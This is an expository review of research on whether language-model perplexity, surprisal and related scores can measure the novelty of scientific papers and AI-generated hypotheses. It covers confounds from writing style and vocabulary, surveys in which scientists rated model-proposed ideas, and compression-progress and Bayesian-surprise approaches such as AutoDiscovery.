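The correlation between log perplexity and a paper's average review rating was 0.03 under Llama-3-8B and at most 0.07 under the other models, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation between log perplexity and journal impact factor was about 0.04. Zhang and Evans report both as highly statistically significant.

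Significance depends on the size of the sample as well as the strength of the relationship. The usual test divides the correlation by its margin of error:

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Here *n* is the number of papers, and researchers usually call a result significant if *t* is above 2 or below −2. With *r* = 0.04 and 100 papers, *t* is 0.4, which can't be distinguished from chance. With the same *r* and the 1,774,065 papers in the impact factor analysis, *t* is 53. The relationship is equally weak in both cases, but the larger sample leaves almost no doubt that it exists.

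The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation that perplexity accounts for. For *r* = 0.04 this is 0.16%, which leaves 99.84% to everything else. If both quantities follow normal distributions, one can also ask how often the more perplexing of two papers would be in the journal with the higher impact factor:

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For *r* = 0.04 the answer is 51.3%. An editor choosing between two manuscripts would do almost as well with a coin.

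The result is similar for prizes. Zhang and Evans compared 127 award-winning papers from AI conferences with 10,639 others, and their test statistics imply an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the model.

These numbers don't rule out a stronger link with novelty. Impact factors and prizes are poor measures of how new a paper is, and a linear correlation can miss a pattern in which high scores go with both very good and very bad outcomes. A weak signal can still be useful for comparing large groups of papers, such as those published in two decades, if the groups don't also differ in writing style.

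### Meaning or style?

Zhang and Evans argue that their score reflects scientific meaning "and not simply phrasing". Their main evidence is the synonym test, in which they used WordNet, a database of related English words, to replace at most ten words per abstract. The scores stayed within half a standard deviation of the originals.

Half a standard deviation is a generous limit, though, because it is larger than some of the differences between groups of papers. Under Llama-3-8B, the papers from the three year-end lists scored 0.45 standard deviations above the average paper, and the retracted papers scored 0.48 above. Ten words are also only 5% of a 200-word abstract, so a full rewrite could change the score by more. WordNet covers mostly general English, so formulas and many specialised terms probably stayed in place.

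Those terms matter because fields differ in how predictable their abstracts are. Zhang and Evans listed the words that most distinguish perplexing abstracts from the rest, and they regard the lists as evidence that the score tracks substance. "Paradigm" and "innovation" were more common in the perplexing half, though an abstract can use "paradigm" without describing novel work. "Follow", "old", "normal" and "examination" were more common in the other half. Zhang and Evans associate "old" with work that builds on extensive earlier research, but it's more likely that clinical abstracts give patients' ages and describe examinations and follow-up visits.

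The comparison of funders has the same weakness. Papers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tended to have high perplexity, and papers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) tended to have low perplexity. Zhang and Evans credit defence agencies with recognising surprising research early. But the regression doesn't control for field, and the NIH funds medical research, whose abstracts often follow a fixed template.

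Rare words are another source of high scores. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compares two predictors of people's novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical words: how improbable the word is in its sentence according to a model (its surprisal), and how rare the word is in English generally. Rarity had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, against 0.45 for surprisal from the smallest model tested, and larger models did worse. Surprisal predicted the ratings best very early in training, when its correlation with rarity was as high as 0.95.

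In Zhang and Evans's 2025 study, the smallest of the four newer models, OLMo-1B, separated the panel's surprising papers from its unsurprising ones most clearly, by 1.31 standard deviations. The largest, Llama-3-8B, separated them least, by 0.92. This is odd because Zhang and Evans expect perplexity to become a better measure of surprise as language models improve. Momen and Zarrieß's finding that small models' scores depend more on rare words may help to explain the result, since the scores may then partly reflect vocabulary. However, their evidence concerns single words in metaphors, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on scientific abstracts.

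### An earlier test with more control over topic

Wang's January 2024 study was much smaller, but it dealt better with differences in topic. Wang collected papers from seven years of a contest in authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Three experts judged the novelty of each paper, and all three agreed that 25 of the 80 usable papers were novel. Those 25 had a higher average surprisal than the rest. Field jargon is unlikely to explain the difference, since every paper addressed the same task.

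Writing style still affected the scores. Three of the eight high-scoring papers that the experts had not judged novel came from one team and reported small improvements to a single method. Wang attributes their high scores to the way the team wrote.

Wang also used the quantum physics example to compare the effects of meaning and wording. ChatGPT wrote twenty paraphrases of the room-temperature sentence and twenty of the low-temperature one. The room-temperature paraphrases still had higher surprisal on average. But the reported statistics imply that in about a quarter of random pairs, the low-temperature sentence would have the higher surprisal because the choice of words outweighed the difference in meaning.

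### Plain English and second-language writers

Research on AI-text detectors shows most clearly that style can change these scores. Many early detectors treated predictable text as a sign that a machine had written it. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written English proficiency test essays from a Chinese forum. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders.

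Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays, intending to leave the arguments unchanged. Richer vocabulary raised the perplexity of the test essays and cut their false-alarm rate from 61% to 12%. Simpler vocabulary lowered the perplexity of the American essays and raised their false-alarm rate from 5% to 57%.

Liang and colleagues found a related gap in research papers. Among 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline preceded ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity. The gap remained after they accounted for review ratings, although the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.033). A filter that treated low perplexity as a lack of novelty would have put these authors at a disadvantage for writing plainly.

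The detection company Turnitin replied that the gap between native and non-native writers appeared only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most abstracts are shorter than that, so the concern still applies to them.

Second-language writing can also be less predictable. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, reproduced the English result on the original essays but found the opposite in Czech. Essays by non-native speakers of Czech had an average surprisal of 3.48 per token, compared with 3.19 for essays by school-age native speakers. A limited vocabulary lowers surprisal, but grammatical errors raise it, and Al Ali and colleagues suggest that errors matter more in Czech because its words take many more forms. They also found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds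 of current detector, which worked without relying on perplexity.

Professional editing is a more direct test because it changes a paper's language but not its research. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after human editing. For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the share wrongly labelled as AI-generated ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. Editing raised this share from 25% to 32% for one detector that uses likelihoods and lowered it from 17% to 8% for one trained on labelled examples.

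The average change in the simplest likelihood score was very small. Light editing may therefore have little effect on the perplexity of a long manuscript, but changing the vocabulary of a short text can affect it a great deal.

AI editing may also make papers more predictable to a model. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI polished letters to a dermatology journal for readability. Detectors then marked 75% to 85% of the letters as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background. Most of the papers in the 2025 perplexity study appeared after ChatGPT came out, so some of their low scores may reflect AI editing.

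### What related studies have found since

As of December 2026, the study by Zhang and Evans appears to have no journal version, independent replication or published critique. Several studies that used other materials or measures are relevant to its claims.

*Tracking divergent thinking*, a journal article from September 2026, supports the use of perplexity. People whose spoken thoughts had higher perplexity did better on tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Perplexity also worked as a measure of the originality of people's solutions to open-ended tasks. Everyone in such tasks answers the same prompts, which removes many of the topic differences that affect comparisons between scientific papers.

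In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) looked for passages that closely resemble recent work, rather than measuring perplexity. They compared more than 26,000 papers from eight fields with fixed-size samples of papers from the preceding five years. The average share of a paper's text with a close match was stable at 0.43% until 2020 and rose to 1.34% in 2025. AI writing tools may have contributed, but the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

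Doron-Arad and Mossel then used a language model to pick out the matches in which both passages made essentially the same scientific point. These also became more common, rising from about 26 a year in 2015–2020 to 139 in 2025. Doron-Arad and Mossel still treat repeated wording and repeated ideas as separate, even though both increased. They note that authors could describe a new finding by combining familiar passages, and that a score for distinctiveness, if people optimised for it, "would reward unusual wording over genuine insight".

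According to its title, the 2025 study also predicts "transformative impact". One common measure of this is disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the older research it built on. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) also used language models to measure novelty, but based the measure on how similar papers' topics are. Across 41 million articles from 1965 to 2020, the more novel papers tended to be less disruptive. Zhang and Evans used journal rank, citations and awards instead of disruption, so their results do not show whether papers with high perplexity go on to displace earlier work.

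## Do predictability scores agree with experts about AI-generated ideas?

People who screen research ideas have less evidence than readers of published abstracts, which usually describe finished research. Nobody has tested the ideas yet, and a language model may have written them. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*) tested predictability scores on ideas of this kind. Thousands of scientists rated hypotheses that language models had proposed for the scientists' own research questions. Standard novelty scores favoured the same hypotheses as the scientists about as often as expected by chance.

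James Evans co-wrote both this study and the 2025 study that linked perplexity to scientific surprise, so hostility to the method probably doesn't explain the result.

### How the scientists came to rate the ideas

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, partly because language models train on so much of it. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each paper's hypotheses, background and research question.

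A question such as "Does A increase B?" nearly gives away the hypothesis that A increases B. Bao and colleagues therefore discarded any background or question containing a sentence too similar to the source paper's hypothesis. Their similarity threshold caught 95% of 20,000 paraphrases of real hypotheses. Two annotators then checked 300 cases for remaining hints. One judged 92% of the cases to be free of hints, and the other 82%.

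Next, 26 models from eight companies read each background and question and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The prompt included instructions to be creative and suggest untested ideas. One question asked how the political mix of people's social media feeds over about six months relates to their feelings towards the opposing party. GPT-4o proposed that seeing more opposing views would make people warmer towards that party. OpenAI's o3 proposed that it would make weak partisans warmer and strong partisans more hostile. The human authors had predicted no effect, reasoning that partisan hostility comes from stable identities.

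Each author received five AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also said how willing they would be to pursue each one. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in academic age, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, but these records can't show whether respondents were unusually keen on AI or hostile to it.

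In this survey, a hypothesis scored 1 for novelty if it only rephrased the background, and 9 if it followed an unconventional line of reasoning that could have impactful and interesting implications. The top of the scale therefore mixes novelty with value. Respondents were also not asked to search the literature, so a highly rated idea may already be in it.

### How the scores work

Most of the scores Bao and colleagues tested compare a hypothesis with the background and question that prompted it. Two of them use n-grams or embeddings. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.

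| Measure | What it calculates | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional perplexity | Perplexity of the hypothesis for a model that has just read the background and question | Tokens the model did not expect |
| Cross-entropy | Average surprisal of the hypothesis's words, judged by how often each occurs in the background and question | Words missing from the background |
| N-gram novelty | Of all the two-word (or three-word) sequences in either text, the share that the texts do not have in common | New phrases |
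| Semantic distance | One minus the similarity of the two texts' embeddings | A change of subject |

The cross-entropy score shows how closely such measures depend on wording. For a hypothesis *g* with |*g*| words, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{w\in g}\log\max\left(P_c(w),10^{-8}\right),$$

where $P_c(w)$ is word *w*'s share of the words in the background and question. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once in a 100-word background adds 4.6 to the sum, while a word that never occurs there adds 18.4. The score mostly counts missing words, and a hypothesis can raise it by using synonyms.

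Conditional perplexity should do better, since a language model can assign a high probability to a synonym that fits. Bao and colleagues averaged it over four base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with about seven billion parameters. Correlations between the models' scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. Zhang and Evans had found similarly high agreement when their five models scored published papers, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. Such agreement doesn't show that the scores measure something real about the ideas, because models trained on similar text will make similar predictions, whether or not those predictions have anything to do with novelty.

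### The scores against the scientists

Bao and colleagues tested the scores on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, without ties. In each pair, a single scientist had rated both hypotheses for novelty, which removes differences between strict and generous raters. A score was right if it ranked the two hypotheses in the same order as the scientist, so guessing would be right half the time.

All the scores in the table performed near chance. Bao and colleagues plot the accuracies without stating each figure in the text, but they report that all were below 61% and that conditional perplexity had "little to no correlation" with the novelty ratings. The sample was large enough to detect a modest effect. If the pairs were independent, guessing would be between 48.6% and 51.4% accurate in 95% of such tests, so a true accuracy of 54% would have been distinguishable from chance.

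The scores might work on easier cases. A practice question from the survey asks why urban pupils do worse in science, and its background lists funding, class size and teacher experience as explanations that researchers have already studied. One hypothesis is that large classes are the cause. The other is that crowded, information-rich surroundings train the brain to respond quickly but make it worse at slow reasoning. Any of these measures would probably detect that the first repeats the background. In the real pairs, models wrote both hypotheses after being told to propose something new, so such repetition was probably much less common.

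Another possible excuse is that the ratings are too noisy for any score to match. Bao and colleagues estimated how far experts agree using 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time. Suppose that each reviewer independently identifies the better paper with probability *p*. Two reviewers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

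$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.61$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.73, so even a perfect score would match a single reviewer only about 73% of the time. If novelty ratings are about as noisy as review scores, noise alone does not explain agreement as low as 50%.

### A model trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings. A reward model takes a text and outputs a number for how much people would favour it. Theirs started from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and learned from pairs in which a scientist had rated hypothesis *a* above hypothesis *b*. For each pair, training reduced the quantity

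$$-\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)-\lambda m\big),$$

where *r* is the model's output, *m* is the gap between the two ratings and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant λ sets how much the size of the gap matters. The quantity is large when the model prefers the wrong hypothesis, and when it prefers the right one by too little. These are the accuracies on novelty, for pairs the model had not seen:

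| Field | One model for all fields | Separate model for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63% | 69% |
| Chemistry | 63% | 60% |
| Medicine | 62% | 67% |
| Social science | 63% | 64% |

Three leading reward models trained by other developers on general human preferences scored between 47% and 51%. The text of a hypothesis evidently contains information about how novel an expert will find it, but perplexity does not capture that information.

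The comparison with perplexity is not quite equal, though, because the trained model was also given the scientist's own hypotheses, which the scores in the first table did not use. Scientists rated AI ideas as less novel when they resembled their own, so the model could have gained accuracy by detecting this resemblance. Some of its success may therefore come from learning what is new to that scientist. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their models encode current taste and will need updating as fields change.

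In all four fields, a model trained on novelty alone matched the scientists' judgements of feasibility only 41% to 49% of the time, so it tended to favour the hypothesis they judged less feasible.

### Why published papers gave a different answer

Perplexity separated the 2025 panel's surprising and unsurprising papers fairly well, but it then failed on AI-generated hypotheses. Several differences between the studies could explain why.

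An unexpected finding can raise an abstract's perplexity, but a hypothesis has no findings yet. Hypotheses are also much shorter, typically one to three sentences, so one odd technical term shifts the average surprisal of a 40-token hypothesis five times as much as that of a 200-token abstract.

The context given to the model also matters. Zhang and Evans scored abstracts from many fields, so the model had to predict each abstract's subject and specialist vocabulary as well as its ideas. Bao and colleagues gave the model the background and question first, and both hypotheses in a pair answered the same question, which removes most differences in topic. If perplexity separated the panel's papers partly by vocabulary, it would lose much of its advantage under these conditions.

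The two groups of experts also had different tasks. The panel picked clear cases, while the authors surveyed later compared five proposals about a problem they had worked on themselves. Those proposals may have differed only slightly in novelty.

Finally, averages over large groups can reveal a difference too small to help anyone choose between two papers, as the impact factor results showed. This can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity also ranked most pairs of the panel's papers correctly.

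The results are therefore compatible, but the later one is more relevant to a predictability filter, because a filter has to select between individual proposals, often for the same problem, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

### Where surprisal does better

Surprisal agrees better with human judgement when the novelty lies in a single word. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* tested 16 language models on metaphors such as "the arrested water shone". On metaphorical words from ordinary English texts, surprisal correlated with people's novelty ratings at between 0.31 and 0.42, depending on the model. When the ratings were reduced to novel or conventional, the best model had an AUROC of 0.82.

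Even that would make a poor filter, because only 353 of the 15,155 words counted as novel. If surprisal in each class roughly followed a normal distribution with the same spread, a threshold that caught half of the novel metaphors would also flag about 1,460 conventional ones, so about nine out of ten flagged words would be false alarms.

As in Momen and Zarrieß's study, small models did better than large ones on these texts. Large models did better on two sets of sentences made for research, one written by linguists and the other by GPT-4o. Word rarity may explain the difference. In the two constructed sets, each word appears in both conventional and novel metaphors, so its rarity doesn't help tell them apart. Larger models' better use of context could then matter more.

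A measure of creativity that works for language may not work for science. In semantic distance tests, a model lists words and is scored on how far apart their meanings are, on the theory that a more creative model will produce a more varied list. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* compared such tests with models' performance in creative writing, divergent thinking and scientific ideation. None of the tests predicted scientific ideation well.

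### The score depends on who wrote the text

The predictability score of an AI-generated idea partly measures whether a model wrote it, because text generated by a model usually looks predictable to that model and to similar ones. Human writing does not raise this problem.

Suppose that a writer *W* produces a text and a model *M* scores it. The expected surprisal per token is

$$H(W)+D(W\,\|\,M),$$

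where *H(W)*, the writer's entropy, measures how varied the writer's choices are, and *D*, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *M*'s expectations differ from the writer's habits. *D* is zero if the writer and the scorer are the same model. To take invented numbers, one model might have an entropy of 1.0 and a divergence of 0.2, giving a typical perplexity of e^1.2, or 3.3. Another might have 1.5 and 0.5, giving e², or 7.4. The second model's ideas would look more than twice as perplexing even if both models had proposed the same ones.

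This could have affected the survey of scientists. The four models that computed conditional perplexity came from the same families as some of the models that wrote the hypotheses, which included newer Llama and DeepSeek models. Hypotheses from these related models may have had lower perplexity than equally novel ones from OpenAI or xAI models. Averaging over four scorers reduces the influence of any one family, but it does not remove differences in how varied the hypothesis-writing models' choices are.

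In a pool that mixes human and AI proposals, the effect could be much larger, judging by the wide gap that Sui found in fiction. A rule that kept the proposals with the highest perplexity would then select mainly for human authorship rather than for novel ideas. A tester could have one model restate every proposal before scoring to make the style more uniform, but this might also remove whatever was unusual about the ideas.

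*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of creative writing, provides some evidence that authorship and novelty are separate. It used Pangram, a commercial detector, to score how much passages resembled AI writing. Pangram identified every AI passage correctly, but the study found no evidence that passages with higher scores contained expressions that readers judged more or less novel.

The same study examined n-gram novelty, here meaning the use of word sequences absent from a model's training data. In an exploratory comparison, unusual sequences were a worse sign in text by leading commercial models than in human text. The estimates are imprecise because the companies do not release their training data. If the pattern holds, a high score would mean different things for human and model text, and no single threshold would suit both.

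### Models tend to have the same ideas

Similar wording matters more if different models also produce similar ideas. Bao and colleagues compared the embeddings of hypotheses that different models proposed for the same paper. The closest matches were between non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length. Jiang and colleagues (2025) had called this kind of convergence an "artificial hivemind". Hypotheses from the same company's models were no more alike than those from different companies' models, perhaps because developers now use similar data and training methods.

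Reasoning models' proposals were more spread out than those of non-reasoning models, scoring 0.15 against 0.09 on one measure. The gap persisted with other embeddings and on 2026 journal articles that had no preprint. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in spread between reasoning models and human authors. Spread measures only how much proposals differ from one another, so random hypotheses would also score high.

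Convergence among models weakens reproduction tests that use several of them, because models that produce similar ideas also miss the same ones. If nineteen non-reasoning models all fail to produce an idea, that is weaker evidence that the idea is new than nineteen independent failures would be. A tester would learn more by including reasoning models.

The models rarely predicted a null result (no effect, relationship or difference). Among 10,000 papers, the human authors predicted one in about 1% of cases. The highest rate for any model was 0.33%, and o3's was 0.02%. In 91% of the cases where the human authors predicted a null result, none of the models did.

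Null hypotheses clearly show that an improbable idea can have probable wording. "Changing people's feeds does not alter their hostility" uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, and its perplexity need not be high, but models almost never give it as an answer to the question about feeds. Anyone can construct a null hypothesis by adding "does not" to a familiar hypothesis, and most of the results would be false or dull. A null hypothesis is worth testing when there was good reason to expect an effect.

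Post-training may contribute to the shortage of null hypotheses. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer than their base versions. But tuning slightly increased the rate for OLMo-3-7B, so it cannot be the only cause. Bao and colleagues suggest that models have few examples to learn from because scientists are reluctant to publish null results.

### From rated ideas to finished research

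In the earlier study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible.

In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned AI or human ideas, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. Compared with reviews of the proposals, scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers who had read only the proposals had therefore overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. A predictability score that matched their novelty ratings perfectly would have had the same error.

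The 2026 survey extends this work to four other areas of science and far more raters, but it does not show whether AI or human ideas are more novel, because the authors rated only the AI hypotheses. Their novelty ratings also depended on who was rating. Authors rated AI hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them.

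Authors also gave novelty little weight when deciding what to pursue. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for a hypothesis's probability of being true raised an author's willingness to pursue it by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, while each extra point for novelty raised it by 0.12.

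## Can a score tell a new idea from noise?

A score based only on improbability would favour random letters over real ideas, so it needs a second condition that noise fails to meet. Researchers have tried requiring that a model can learn from the text, that an experiment changes the model's beliefs, that the parts of an idea fit together, or that the work is good.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber proposed solving the noisy TV problem by rewarding learning instead of prediction error. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that data are interesting only while an observer is still finding better ways to compress them. By this standard, total darkness and a noisy TV are equally boring, because an agent watching either one doesn't get better at compressing what it sees.

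For a text *D* and a language model, the simplest version is to add up the surprisals of the text's tokens, let the model learn from the text, and add them up again. The fall in the total is the progress:

$$\text{progress}=L_{\text{before}}(D)-L_{\text{after}}(D)$$

Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity. An observer who knows no physics needs many bits to store a record of falling apples. After learning the law, the observer can predict everything in the record except the small measurement errors. A list of random digits takes as many bits after study as before, so it scores zero.

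Large models complicate this because they can memorise random digits, which makes the digits look learnable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore count the size of the model *M* as well as the data it leaves unexplained:

$$\text{total}=L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

Memorising 1,000 random bits adds about 1,000 bits to the model and removes 1,000 from the data, so their combined length does not change. If a 100-bit rule compresses 1,000 bits of data to 300, the combined length falls from 1,000 bits to 400.

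A model may learn something from one text that makes other text easier to predict. A new observation may have a pattern of its own, but it may also shorten the description of older data, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the most interesting case. General relativity, for example, explained deviations from Newton's predictions that astronomers had already recorded.

### Trying it on text

The LessWrong commenter was testing this idea when they found an OpenAI announcement more "novel" than the article on LK-99. In the same thread, *ideas for benchmarking llm creativity*, Branwen objected that Schmidhuber had never got such methods working on more than toy problems. The code repository *detect bs text*, by wassname, lists scores, apparently perplexities, for the same two documents and five others, before and after the model received what seems to be a summary of the text.

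| Document, as labelled | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to Fauci | 21.06 | 18.60 | 11.7% |
| OpenAI board announcement | 8.55 | 7.57 | 11.5% |
| Wikipedia on LK-99 | 18.05 | 16.93 | 6.2% |
| "Bad" machine learning text | 12.46 | 12.28 | 1.4% |
| "Good" machine learning text | 22.66 | 22.73 | −0.3% |
| Schmidhuber on novelty and surprise | 28.31 | 29.56 | −4.4% |
| AI-generated fake paper | 7.09 | 7.85 | −10.8% |

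The LK-99 article's perplexity fell by more points than the announcement's (1.12 against 0.98) but by a smaller percentage. The theory is stated in bits, and a given percentage fall in perplexity saves the same number of bits per token whatever the starting point. By that standard the announcement improved more, saving 0.18 bits per token against the article's 0.09. The fake paper came last, as it should, but the "good" machine learning text scored below the "bad" one.

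Seven documents are too few to show whether the method works, but they suggest why it might fail. A model that learns from one text also learns its names, format and recurring phrases, all of which make the text easier to predict. Checking whether the text helps the model predict *other* documents on the subject would remove some of this effect.

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, separated noise from structure more successfully. They used the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They added a layer to the middle of the network and trained it to pass on only information that helps predict later tokens. A second component predicted each new state from the earlier ones. The score is the amount of information in the new state that this component failed to predict.

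An experiment compared the new score with ordinary prediction error on four kinds of artificial sequence. Two came from sources the model had memorised, one was random, and one came from unfamiliar sources whose rules the model had to infer from the sequence itself. Prediction error was highest for the random sequences. The new score was high only for the unfamiliar sources, because remembering random tokens doesn't help a model predict later ones. Among sequences from unfamiliar sources, the score also correlated with the complexity of the rules (0.37, after controlling for prediction error).

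When Herrmann and colleagues added the layer to a Llama model with three billion parameters, literature and code scored higher than random or memorised text. The score can therefore separate real language from noise. But it measures how much a model has to work out while reading, so an intricate argument could score high even if it has been in textbooks for a century.

Compression progress has another drawback as a filter, which is that someone must train the model on a text to find out whether the training was worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can predict future progress. Under two of the three assumptions they examine about what data are like, the probability of another breakthrough is roughly

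$$P(\text{further progress})\approx 2^{-(t-m)},$$

where *m* is the complexity of the model that brought the last breakthrough and *t* is the complexity the search has reached since, both in bits. Each further bit without progress halves the chance. They confirmed the trend on three simple computing systems, not on text. The rule also needs a history of attempts, so it can help decide when to abandon a line of research but not which of two fresh proposals to start.

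### Rewarding a change of belief

An observer may learn nothing from a very improbable event. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 10 bits. A mixed sequence leaves the observer believing that the coin is fair, but ten heads in a row would make most people suspect a trick. Bayesian surprise measures this change in belief.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to guide a system that explores a dataset without a research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it on the data, and proposes more hypotheses based on the results. To measure its surprise, it asks a language model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, shows the model the results, and asks *n* more times.

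The system represents each belief as a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. If the model answers "true" $k_0$ times before seeing the results and $k_1$ times afterwards, the two distributions are

$$\text{prior}=\text{Beta}(1+k_0,\;1+n-k_0)$$

$$\text{posterior}=\text{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\;1+(n-k_0)+(n-k_1)).$$

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. The system receives a reward of 1 if this mean crosses or lands exactly on 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

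Suppose the model labels a hypothesis true in eight of ten samples, which gives a prior of Beta(9, 3) with a mean of 0.75. After seeing the results, the model labels it true in only one of ten samples, which gives a posterior of Beta(10, 12) with a mean of 0.45. The system receives a reward because the mean has crossed 0.5. The table compares this case with two others.

| "True" before | "True" after | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
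|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 2.59 | 0 |

The last row shows the largest surprise but receives no reward. The posterior pools both sets of answers, so the nine early "true" verdicts keep the mean above 0.5 even though the model's answers have clearly changed. A smaller shift, from six "true" verdicts to three, receives the full reward.

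Random data should not earn rewards in the long run, because a result that the model identifies as noise gives it no reason to update its beliefs. But if a real effect is too weak to show up in a small, noisy sample, the model may drop a correct belief, and the system will record the change as a discovery. Agarwal and colleagues found that beliefs flipped from true to false more often than from false to true, and weak effects in small samples may explain some of those flips.

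The human evaluation covered 1,620 hypotheses that the system generated from four datasets, using four different rewards. The alternative rewards came from asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with postgraduate training in science or engineering rated each hypothesis.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
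|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is strong evidence that measuring a change of belief works better than asking a model what is surprising. The other two columns hardly vary. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search, but the surprising findings may instead have been no more interesting or useful than the rest. The evaluation did not test whether anyone had already published the findings, so it supports Bayesian surprise as a measure of what people find surprising, but not of what is new to the literature.

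### Findings that keep looking new

AutoDiscovery asked the model for its prior belief about each hypothesis as though the system had discovered nothing so far. Suppose it finds, to the model's surprise, that large fish species evolve more slowly than small ones. It then tests whether the largest tenth of species evolve more slowly than the rest. Anyone who remembered the first result would expect the second, but the model's prior does not include the first result, so the system collects another reward. (The example is invented.)

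Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues corrected this in June 2026 in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They first asked experts to judge hypotheses alongside the five most similar ones that the system had already tested. The experts thought that 13 of the 44 neuroscience results that AutoDiscovery counted as surprising were largely predictable from earlier findings, as were 8 of the 32 in social science.

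The correction shows the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, before asking for its prior. A result now counts as surprising if the model's average verdict, on a 0-to-1 scale, moves at least 0.3 from this updated prior. This rule also removes the oddity in the worked example, since a model that goes from nine "true" verdicts to two has moved by 0.7.

Across five datasets, updating the model on earlier findings reduced the average number of surprises from 85 to 53 per run of 200 hypotheses. It removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, where the earlier findings had shifted the model's predictions in the wrong direction.

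Rewarding the system for corrected surprises did not help it find more of them. The reward influenced which line of inquiry the system extended, but the system still picked the next hypothesis in that line at random. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how the system picks hypotheses. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier findings alone move the model's belief by more than 0.2, and it prefers hypotheses unlike those already tested. This raised total corrected surprise by 31% on average.

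The skipping rule discards redundant hypotheses, but it also discards those that look settled by earlier findings and then turn out the other way. These reversals are among the most valuable results a scientist can get. The rule can't distinguish the two because it depends only on how far the belief moved, not on whether it moved towards the truth.

### Ideas that fit together but occur to nobody

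In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for research directions that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They had a language model break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped statements with the same meaning. This produced 273 reusable "idea atoms", and a typical paper combines about three of them.

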